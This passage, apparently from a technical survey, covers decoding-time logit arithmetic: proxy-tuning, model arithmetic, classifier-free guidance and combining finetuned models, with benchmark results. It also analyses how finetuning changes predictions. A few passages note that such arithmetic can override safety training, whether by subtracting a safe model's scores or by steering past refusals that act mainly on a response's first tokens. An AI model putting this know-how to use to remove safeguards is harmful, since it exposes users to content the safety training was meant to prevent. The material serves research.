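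A variant of the method trains the expert to complement the target, using 10,000 pairs of answers to maths problems in which one model was right and the other wrong. This raised the average score from 42.5 to 43.5 but lowered the programming score from 54.1 to 52.4, probably because all the pairs were about maths.

#### Differences learned through reinforcement learning

In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) transferred the effect of reinforcement learning on maths problems. They first fed text written by a model trained this way to its base version and found that the base model's top choice matched the next token more than 95% of the time. If the training changes only a few decisions, such as whether to check a result, a small model might learn much the same changes as a large one.

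They steered Qwen2.5-32B with model pairs of three sizes. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks. The 32B model averaged 45.3 without finetuning and 58.8 when it was itself finetuned with reinforcement learning.

| Size of the small pair | Small reinforcement-trained model alone | 32B model steered by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | not reported | 49.3 |
| 7B | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| 14B | 53.5 | 56.2 |

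With the 14B pair, the method recovered an average of 85% of the improvement from training the 32B model directly. On AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, it recovered 62%. The 1.5B pair did much worse, partly because the expert had been trained with a different prompt format.

As with Llama 2, much of the gain came from the small expert. The 14B expert alone was within about 5 points of the directly trained 32B model, and adding the 32B model closed half of that gap. Steering the 32B model with the 7B pair worked about as well as training a 14B model, which would take much less compute to run. The method makes more sense when someone has already trained the small expert.

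The approach also worked on other models and tasks. A pair of 8B models raised Llama-3.1-70B's GSM8K score from 56.1 to 82.2, although the small model's training had included GSM8K problems. On three coding benchmarks, a pair of 7B models raised a 14B model's average score from 62.1 to 66.5. Ouyang and colleagues also found that transfer worked better when the logit differences were more alike across model sizes, as expected under the formula's central assumption.

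The target can also be a model that has already been finetuned. In another ThinkLogit experiment, the target was the 32B model that already had long-reasoning training, and the expert was a 1.5B model with additional reinforcement learning. The target's score rose slightly, from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025, even though the expert alone scored only 30.0 and 23.8.

### Models with different vocabularies

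The need for a shared vocabulary restricts the choice of small models, since developers often use their own.

One workaround is to match each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. ThinkLogit used this to apply the same Qwen-based pair to models from Meta, Ai2 and LG. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose for all three, by as much as 25.9 percentage points for LG's EXAONE-3.5-32B. The matching only has to be done once, but it is approximate, because a word that is a single token in one vocabulary may be split in two in the other.

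*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ByteSampler, a method that converts each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, so it doesn't need to match tokens. A byte is a unit of stored text with 256 possible values, and an ordinary English letter takes one byte.

Suppose the text so far is "hypot". To find the probability that the next byte is "h", ByteSampler adds up the probabilities of the token sequences that spell "hypoth", including those whose last token extends past it, as in "hypothesis". It then compares this total with the totals for the other possible bytes. It counts only sequences that the model's tokenizer would produce, which keeps their number manageable. Once all three models predict bytes, the proxy-tuning formula applies as usual.

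The researchers used this to steer Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, with a 1-billion-parameter pair from Ai2's OLMo 2 family.

| Test | Llama 8B untuned | OLMo 1B expert alone | Llama 8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The GSM8K result is the most convincing. The prompt's five worked examples showed the untuned model what a solution should look like, and the combination still beat both of its components by more than 20 points. The untuned model's MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the improvement on MMLU probably came from learning how to respond. The comparison didn't include a directly tuned Llama model, so the share of the gap closed is unknown.

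Hayase and colleagues tested ByteSampler with the tokenizers of many open models, including Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. It doesn't support the Llama 2, Gemma or Kimi K2 tokenizers.

### Access to the scores

Proxy-tuning needs the large model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step. A short list of the most probable tokens is a poor substitute, because the method can't promote a token whose score is missing. The maths expert's hash symbols, for instance, might never appear in the large model's top five.

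Commercial interfaces give only partial access, such as the 100 log-probabilities per token from GPT-3 Ada or the five from GPT-3.5. Some also offer logit bias, which lets users add chosen numbers to the scores of particular tokens. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) note in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that major hosted services and open inference software document such a control.

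In principle, logit bias lets a user proxy-tune a large model without seeing any of its scores. For each token, the user would compute the difference between the two small models' logits and submit it as the bias in a separate request. The interface would have to accept biases for enough tokens and continue a partly written response, which GPT-3.5's did not.

Cohen and colleagues studied a simpler use of the control, applying one fixed set of biases throughout the response. They estimated the biases by sampling answers and checking which were correct. The biases improved a model's results on maths and reasoning benchmarks. A fixed bias can encourage a model to finish sooner or to use a certain format, but it can't make "Wait" more likely only after a mistake. A logit difference can, because it is recalculated for each token.

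Providers also have a reason to restrict access. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* cites earlier work that used the same kind of arithmetic to override a model's safety training.

### Computing cost

Proxy-tuning avoids training the large model but requires more computation for every response. The table gives measured slowdowns relative to running one model of the target's size. The last row covers the conversion to bytes without any steering.

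| Setup | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B with a 7B pair | 2.3 to 2.5 times |
| Llama 2 70B with a 7B pair | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B pair | 1.3 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B generating bytes instead of tokens | 4.9 times |

The overhead is smallest when the pair is much smaller than the target, but the slowdowns are still larger than one would expect from the parameter counts. Two 1.5B models add only about a tenth to the size of a 32B model, yet speed fell from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, mainly because the experiments ran the models one after another. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues ran the three models in parallel and got about the same speed as a directly tuned model, but with three GPUs instead of one. For long reasoning, the responses are also much longer, which further increases the total generation time.

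Running the small models less often could save time. In the Llama 2 tests, steering changed the large model's top choice for only 14% to 25% of tokens, most often near the start of a response. But steering only the first few tokens worked poorly, because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly afterwards.

The small models can sometimes be much simpler. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the same formula to shift a large model's predictions from one body of training text towards another. The method worked well even with a pair of trigram models, which add almost no computation. A trigram model was a poor amateur for contrastive decoding because it had to make the same kinds of mistakes as the expert, but in this method it only has to capture how two collections of text differ.

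#### Training the large model on the difference

When the large model's weights are available, the logit difference can be used to train it instead, so that it can then generate text without the small models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the large model write its own responses, then uses the difference between the two small models' log-probabilities to determine which tokens to make more likely. This difference is the implicit reward from the previous section, applied to a different model.

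Transferring the effect of reinforcement learning from a 1.5B model to a 7B one took about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs, not counting the small model's training. The result was better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7B model, and the whole process took less time. The benefit depended on which checkpoint of the small model was used to compute the difference, so training the small model for longer doesn't necessarily improve the transfer.

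*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined which differences between an expert's and an anti-expert's predictions are useful for training an 8B Qwen3 model. Every difference that came from training on the task helped, and its relevance to the task mattered more than its magnitude. A 4B expert trained with reinforcement learning also produced a large gain when paired with a 1.7B anti-expert, which was not the model it was trained from, although that difference mixes the effects of training and model size.

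## Combining several models and prompts in one formula

The methods so far steer with a single logit difference, but a chatbot for children might need simpler words, a cheerful tone and less toxicity all at once. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) introduced model arithmetic, which adds and subtracts any number of predictions. Most of these predictions come from one model given different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), so they need no training. In one example, a model told that it was a child wrote a fairy tale about a princess and a grumpy dragon. After subtracting 0.6 times the scores the same model gave when told that it was an adult, the story featured a rainbow unicorn that pooped ice cream.

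### What the weighted sum optimises

Suppose we want a new distribution P that is close to some models' predictions and far from others'. Give each model a weight, positive to attract P and negative to repel it, and choose P to minimise

sum over models of (weight × KL divergence of P from that model)

Let W be the total of the weights. Writing out the KL divergences turns this into

W × average log-probability under P − average weighted sum of the models' log-probabilities

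where both averages are over tokens drawn from P. Now divide the weighted sum by W and apply a softmax, and call the resulting distribution R. The expression above then equals

W × KL divergence of P from R + a constant

If W is positive, this is smallest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best choice is P = R, which means

new scores = weighted sum of the models' log-probabilities ÷ W

If W is negative, the same expression pushes P as far from R as possible, which is useless. If W is zero, as with weights of 1 and −1, the best P puts all its probability on the token with the largest logit difference. The original contrastive decoding score picks the same token when its plausibility threshold is removed, which is how it picked "NetMessage".

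The earlier methods differ only in their weights. PreAdd, last in the table, subtracts the scores a model produces under a prompt that encourages toxic text.

| Method | Weighted sum | W |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, proxy-tuning | target + α × expert − α × anti-expert | 1 |
| Contrastive decoding with adjustable strength | (1 + α) × expert − α × amateur | 1 |
| Classifier-free guidance | α × prompted − (α − 1) × unprompted | 1 |
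| PreAdd | target − 0.6 × toxic prompt | 0.4 |

Dividing PreAdd's sum by 0.4 gives 2.5 × target − 1.5 × toxic prompt, which is the two-model formula at α = 1.5. Weights in this notation can be misleading because the steering strength, α, grows without limit as the subtracted weight approaches 1. For example, a subtracted weight of 0.96 corresponds to α = 24.

### Unions and classifiers

A weighted sum rarely produces a token that has a near-zero probability under one of the models. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.4 when the model plays an alien and 0.001 when it plays a human. With equal weights, the token's combined score is only 0.02. The union operator takes the higher of the two probabilities, 0.4, and rescales afterwards. It gives a weight of 1 to whichever model assigns the token the higher probability and 0 to the other. The derivation above still holds, because it allows the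 weights to vary between tokens as long as W is the same for all of them. Taking the lower probability instead gives an intersection.

The union is most useful inside a subtraction:

target − 0.96 × union(target, toxic prompt)

If the toxic prompt makes a token less likely, the union equals the target's prediction, so the token keeps its original weight. Only tokens that the toxic prompt makes more likely lose weight. Plain subtraction also boosts every token that the toxic prompt makes less likely, whether or not it fits the sentence. At PreAdd's setting, a token that is half as likely under the toxic prompt gets 2.8 times its original weight.

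A formula can also include a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text has some property, such as formality. The classifier term adds the logarithm of that probability for the text so far followed by the candidate token. This term doesn't count towards W. Running a classifier on the whole vocabulary would take too long, so Dekoninck and colleagues run it only on the most probable tokens.

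### Toxicity and attribute control

To test the formulas, Dekoninck and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's politics forum. The table shows the replies' average toxicity score from Perspective API and their perplexity under the unmodified model. Lower is better for both.

| Formula | Llama 2 13B toxicity | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Pythia 12B toxicity | Pythia 12B perplexity |
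|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.288 | 13.5 | 0.264 | 22.9 |
| Model + toxicity classifier | 0.234 | 14.7 | 0.212 | 24.4 |
| PreAdd | 0.208 | 12.7 | 0.183 | 32.4 |
| Union subtraction | 0.201 | 11.1 | 0.170 | 22.9 |
| Union subtraction + classifier | 0.172 | 11.4 | 0.148 | 23.9 |

The union alone improved perplexity more clearly than toxicity, and on a third model, MPT-7B, its toxicity score was slightly worse than PreAdd's (0.193 against 0.190). Adding the classifier gave the lowest toxicity on all three models. GPT-4's judgments, which covered both toxicity and relevance, showed a smaller difference, favoring the full formula over PreAdd for 43% of the Llama replies and PreAdd for 35%.

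Subtracting a prompt only works if the model can follow that prompt. With the smallest GPT-2, PreAdd and the union both only lowered toxicity from 0.30 to 0.28.

In another experiment, the team combined happy, simple, sporty and helpful versions of a Llama 2 chat model and varied one weight at a time over 1,000 tasks. Most attributes became stronger roughly in proportion to their share of the total weight. Perplexity stayed at or below 6.2, compared with up to 4.8 for the prompted models alone. But changing one attribute could have side effects. When the formula subtracted the "simple" prompt, which asks for language suited to a five-year-old, the model twice refused to describe the taste of chicken soup, saying it was only a machine. The prompt probably encourages playfulness as well as short words, so subtracting it removed both.

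### Fewer model runs

A formula with four terms normally takes four model runs per token. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce this with speculative sampling, the draft-and-check method that also speeds up contrastive decoding. Some of the formula's terms draft several tokens, and the remaining terms check them together. A drafted token is kept if the full formula gives it at least as high a probability as the draft did. Otherwise, it is kept with a probability equal to the formula's probability divided by the draft's. A rejected token is replaced by a draw from the tokens to which the draft gave too low a probability. The output has the same distribution as it would if every term were run for every token.

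The saving depends on how closely the draft's predictions match those of the full formula. In the first section's three-token example, tokens drafted from the target would be accepted 67% of the time at α = 1 and 48% at α = 2. In the team's tests of one four-term formula, speculative sampling cut the number of model runs per token from 4 to 1.32 and the time per token from 97 milliseconds to 43, compared with 25 milliseconds for a single model.

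### Contrasting a model with and without its prompt

Image generators once used a separate classifier to push a picture towards its description. Classifier-free guidance gets the same signal from the generator itself. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text came from a given prompt is proportional to the text's probability with the prompt divided by its probability without it. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied this to language models:

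new scores = scores without the prompt + α × (scores with the prompt − scores without it)

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's influence. At α = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and from 73.0% to 76.9% on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA it fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. Contrasting a large model with a small one also improved the prediction of endings and worsened factual recall.

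Guidance also makes samples less varied. A 350-million-parameter coding model solved 11.0% of problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at α = 1.1 and 8.6% at α = 2. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell even at α = 1.1, from 22.0% to 20.1%.

The subtracted prompt can also contain text. For the chatbot GPT4All, Sanchez and colleagues subtracted the scores under the default system prompt and added those under an edited one that, for example, asked for a sad response. At α = 3, human judges thought the guided response followed the edited prompt better in 75% of comparisons. Guided responses stayed just as relevant to the user's question at that setting, but became less relevant from α = 4.

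Chatbots of that period often ignored system prompts, so guidance had plenty of room to help. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, found that guidance with a plausibility threshold still helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It added little or nothing once they had trained the model with DPO to prefer responses that obeyed the system prompt. Such training may be one reason guidance is not widely used with language models, as *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

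#### Steering a remote model with private context

*CoSteer* (2026) applies the same contrast across two models so that a user can get personalised text without uploading personal data. A large model in the cloud receives only the user's question. A small model on the user's device predicts the next token twice, once with private context, such as a profile or past writing, and once without it. The device adds the difference to the large model's scores, as in proxy-tuning, except that the difference comes from a prompt instead of finetuning. It then chooses a token and sends back only that token.

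The method adjusts the large model's scores through an optimisation with up to 20 steps per token. Each step only adds another multiple of the same difference to those scores, so the result is the common formula with one fixed α that depends on the settings.

A 1.5-billion-parameter helper raised Qwen2.5-7B's personalisation score on a writing benchmark from 7.63 to 8.50, close to the 8.60 it reached when it was given the private context directly. Qwen3-32B gained much less from a 0.6-billion-parameter helper. Its score on a test of how well responses matched a preference for creative writing stayed at 0.786, compared with 0.910 when it was given the context.

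The privacy protection is also incomplete. The cloud model receives every token of the response, so any private detail in it reaches the company. A filter on the device could catch some of these details.

### When two attributes overlap

Suppose a model is choosing the first word of an email, and we want the email to be both formal and polite. Adding both differences to the plain model's scores gives

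plain + (formal − plain) + (polite − plain) = formal + polite − plain

The weights sum to 1, so the formula satisfies the condition on W. The table uses invented probabilities and includes a cheerful prompt for comparison.

| Word | Plain | Formal | Polite | Cheerful | Formal and polite combined | Formal and cheerful combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
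| Hey | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Greetings | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

The formal and polite prompts each triple the probability of "Greetings", so the formula multiplies its weight by nine. This makes it the top choice, which neither prompt does alone. The formal prompt makes "Hey" less likely, while the cheerful prompt makes it more likely. Combining these two produces text that is less formal than with the formal prompt alone and less cheerful than with the cheerful prompt alone.

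Bayes' rule shows that adding the two differences is correct if, for any given text, knowing that it is formal tells us nothing more about whether it is polite. The most extreme violation of this condition is when we add the same attribute twice. The attribute should count once, but the formula gives α = 2.

Attributes that rarely occur together are also hard to combine. GeDi, the earlier detoxification method, can also steer towards topics and sentiments. According to *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022), the relevance of its business texts fell from 75.7 to 54.3 when they also had to be positive. *C3TG* (2025) tries to limit such side effects. It measures how strongly attributes correlate and penalises unwanted changes more heavily in those most closely linked to the target.

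### Combining finetuned models

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines models trained for different rewards. If the models were all trained from the same starting model with the same penalty β, each model's log-probability difference from the starting model equals its reward divided by β, plus a constant. To optimise a weighted sum of the rewards, we can therefore add the differences, with the same weights, to the starting model's log-probabilities. When the weights sum to 1, the starting model cancels, leaving a weighted average of the finetuned models' log-probabilities.

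With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, this multi-objective decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining for each mix of objectives balanced harmlessness and humour better, but took much more compute.

Shi and colleagues also combined three Tülu models, which can't have had the same starting model because they differ in size. Toxicity is the only measure on which a lower score is better.

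| Model or combination | Reasoning | Maths | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| General preference model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

With equal weights, the combination scored higher on reasoning than any of the three models but lower on coding than all of them. With three-quarters of the weight on the coding model, it scored higher on coding than that model did alone, so the individual models' scores are poor predictors of the combination's score.

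The formula can also give a model a negative weight. This is a safety concern because it can make the output more harmful without anyone training a deliberately unsafe model. Taking 5 times the scores of a model trained to be helpful and subtracting 4 times the scores of a model trained to be safe lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9.

### Whether the differences add up

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) proved in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* that addition is exact if at most one finetuned model differs from the base model at any given token. The other differences are then zero, so the combination follows whichever model differs from the base. In a toy test, one model replaced A with B, another replaced C with D, and the combination made both replacements perfectly.

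Real skills overlap more. Kumar and colleagues added the differences from a maths expert and a coding expert to their base model, Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Base model | Maths expert | Coding expert | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 3.2 | 50.2 | 3.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH | 16.3 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 3.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 39.4 |

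The combination was better at coding than the coding expert, but it lost 9 points on GSM8K, even though coding training alone had left that score unchanged. With more than two experts, text quality fell sharply, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to unstable predictions of when to stop. Every expert must predict when to end a response, so their differences are bound to overlap there.

Other work also finds that adding terms makes the problem harder. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), the reward for the worst-served objective fell as the number of objectives grew, even with a method designed to protect that objective. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) transfers the prediction differences from several small expert models to a large model and adjusts their strengths during generation, but conflicts between tasks still limited its performance on TriviaQA.

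Arithmetic on logits can still be meaningful. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, generated a response to one prompt from a weighted sum of the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. But they chose the weights to reproduce a known target, whereas someone who adds "formal" to "polite" is only guessing that weights of 1 will work.

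Averaging probabilities may be safer than averaging logits when a system must handle several tasks without knowing which one comes next. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) found that averaging probabilities consistently worked better across a set of task experts. This fits Hinton's distinction between mixtures and products, since an expert on the wrong task can rule out a good token in a product by giving it a very low probability, but cannot do so in a mixture.

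## What the differences show about how finetuning changes a model

The difference between a finetuned model's predictions and its base model's also shows, token by token, what finetuning changed. Researchers have used it to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining (its initial training on huge amounts of text), while finetuning mostly teaches it a style and format for responding to users. The hypothesis comes from a 2023 paper on LIMA, a model that followed instructions well after finetuning on only 1,000 examples.

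If the hypothesis is right, the logit difference should mostly reflect style. Adding it to a larger base model's logits should then produce answers that draw on the larger model's knowledge.

### Scaling pretraining and finetuning separately

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tested the second prediction. Their method, emulated finetuning, uses the same formula as proxy-tuning at α = 1, and the two groups worked on it at about the same time. Mitchell and colleagues applied it in both directions. Up-scaling, the usual proxy-tuning arrangement, estimates the result of large-scale pretraining and small-scale finetuning. Down-scaling adds a large pair's difference to a small base model. This has little practical use, because anyone who can run the large finetuned model could use it directly, but it shows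 the effect of scaling up only the finetuning.

One example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth as well as to two cities. The small finetuned model favors only cities, but doesn't single out the correct one. The large base model gives high probability to correct facts, including ones that don't answer the question. Adding the difference between the small models' predictions to the large model's predictions suppresses the year and leaves the correct city as the most likely answer.

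The experiments covered the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large base models of 65 to 180 billion. The prompts were 256 everyday requests to a chatbot and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 scored each response for helpfulness by estimating how likely a critical user was to be satisfied with it, and also checked it for factual errors.

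On a scale where the small finetuned model scores 0 and the large one scores 1, up-scaling scored nearly 0.7 on factuality, averaged across the families and prompts. It improved helpfulness less. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. These results fit the hypothesis. Any finetuned model's predictions equal its base model's predictions plus a difference, so calling the first part "knowledge" and the second "behaviour" is only a choice of labels. The evidence for the hypothesis is that changing the size of the model that supplied each part affected the two scores differently.

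The scores depend heavily on GPT-4. Mitchell and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each of 100 responses contained a factual error, and the crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 only 61% of the time. The responses came from a model that made errors about half the time, so random guessing would have given about 50% agreement. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77%. GPT-4 was probably more accurate than the crowdworkers, but checking only disagreements can't reveal errors that both missed. For helpfulness, the team relied on earlier studies of GPT-4 as a judge.

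### The words that proxy-tuning promotes

Liu and colleagues looked for style in the individual tokens of their proxy-tuned Llama 2 13B. At each step, they took the model's most probable token and measured how much proxy-tuning had raised its probability.

Liu and colleagues compared the two sides of each equation in solutions to GSM8K maths problems. Writing the left side of "13 − 4 = 9" means deciding what to calculate, while the right side has only one correct answer. Proxy-tuning raised token probabilities by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right. They conclude that it contributes more to working out the reasoning steps than to stating facts. But the right side also has less room for improvement, because once the text contains "13 − 4 =", the untuned model probably already gives "9" a high probability.

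On TruthfulQA, the ten words with the largest rises were "Here", "Additionally", "There", "While", "several", "It", "provide", "respect", "common" and "personal". They often appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Most of these words affect style, but the list includes only tokens that appeared at least 100 times, which rules out most names and technical terms. Ordinary words can also express a factual claim, such as that a belief is a common myth.

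### Where finetuned and base models disagree

A more direct test is to count the positions where finetuning changes the prediction. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in the answers, they gave the base model the prompt and the preceding tokens, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

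The chat model's choice was also the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and was in the base model's top three at 92.2%. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were mostly top choices for both models. The tokens the base model ranked lower were often words like "However", "Thank", "Here" and "cannot". Two other finetuned 7B models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, gave similar results. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the comparison on models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that disagreement was more common where the base model was less certain.

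It is hard to say whether 77.7% agreement is high. Many tokens just complete a word or a set phrase, and two unrelated models would agree on most of those. The method also makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model always sees the chat model's text. After "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can continue with a good answer, but it might never have started that way. If two models that disagree on 22.3% of tokens each wrote their own answer, the answers would diverge after only four or five tokens on average.

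#### Safety training and the first few tokens

Lin and colleagues also found that the two models' predictions grew closer as the response went on. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for safety training. Using 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, they calculated the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models at each token of the answer. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

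Safety training may only need to change how a response begins. Llama 2's chat model began its responses to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin with a refusal rarely go on to help. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal also gets little training on what to do after any other opening.

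Other training methods have a less concentrated effect. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes one that trains models to reason about safety. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and stayed low on general prompts.

### A few tokens that decide the answer

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also changes few predictions, but those changes can have large effects. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. The SimpleRL version, trained with a more constrained method, made almost the same predictions as the base model at more than 98% of positions. For the version trained with DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the base model, the share was still more than 83%. Supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers,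 changed predictions at many more positions, so not all finetuning changes so few.

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changes matter by letting one model write the response and taking a token from the other wherever their predictions differed by more than a set amount. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

| Main writer | Source of the other tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy of main writer alone | Accuracy with changes |
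|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing a small share of the tokens was enough to create or erase the whole improvement. The base model's replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, but they made the solutions go wrong.

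*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the first word from that of later choices, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, a version trained with reinforcement learning, and 120 AIME problems. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem".

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
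| Same opening, plus the base model's own top token wherever the two models' top choices differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The single word "Alright" recovered about a third of the improvement, which is good evidence that the base model was already capable of part of it. But most of the rest depended on the trained model's later choices. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit of those choices, and neither did a sampling method that favours responses to which the base model already assigns a high probability.

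In the fourth row, the trained model's choices replaced only about 4% of the tokens, but that is roughly 250 in an average response. They also nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The base model wrote the other 96%, but it was continuing a solution it would rarely have produced alone.

#### Choosing among the base model's candidates

Where finetuning changes a model's predictions, the tokens it favors are usually ones that the base model already ranked highly. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the trained model's top choice was almost always among the base model's top five, with an average rank of about 2. The top choice tended to change where the base model was uncertain. Where Meng and colleagues found large differences, more than 80% of the DAPO model's top choices were in the base model's top three, and about 5% had a probability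 below 0.01 under the base model.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), reinforcement learning mainly shifted the model's predictions of logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised finetuning also shifted its predictions of many words unrelated to the task. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that a base model and a reasoning model disagreed mostly early in the response and on words related to planning. However, the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the reasoning model had 8 billion, so some of the disagreement may come from model size.

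Meng and colleagues interpret their results to mean that finetuning selects among options the model already had rather than inventing new ones. This describes individual tokens well but is less informative about ability. A weak chess player may consider many of the same moves as a strong one, and much of the strong player's skill lies in choosing between them.

### How much of finetuning is style

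The best evidence that finetuning is superficial is that simpler methods can reproduce much of its effect. Lin and colleagues gave base models a system prompt and three fixed examples of well-written answers, then tested them on their own set of 1,000 instructions. The strong base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, matched or beat their finetuned versions.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the superficial part. The researchers trained the last layer of Llama 2's base models, which converts the network's internal state into logits, to imitate the chat models, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Any improvement therefore had to come from using the network's existing calculations differently. This removed all the toxic and unsafe responses in their tests. On average, it also recovered 78% of the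 chat models' improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% in maths.

The remaining gap includes mistakes that matter. In one problem about pastry costs, the modified base model set out the solution clearly and calculated each item's cost correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model correctly gave $694. This one-digit difference would add as much to a count of changed tokens as a change from "The" to "Therefore".

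#### Improvement with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They finetuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or questions that require several facts. Formatting errors fell little after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But accuracy kept rising, roughly in proportion to a power of the number of examples, and reasoning errors kept falling.

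Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems after finetuning on the 1,000 general LIMA examples, and 46.5% after finetuning on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's only 0.24% of the time. Judgments by language models can therefore favor style so strongly that they hide a large difference in ability. This is a reason to be cautious about the helpfulness results from emulated finetuning, which also relied on a GPT model's judgments.

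Finetuning can add knowledge too. Raghavendra and colleagues finetuned a model on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended, then asked it two-step questions, such as to name the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%, and reached 55% when the model had first been trained on multi-step questions about older facts. This contradicts the strict claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, although 100 events are very few compared with what pretraining covers.

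Rising accuracy is more ambiguous. More examples might teach a model new mathematics, or they might make it use what it knows more reliably.

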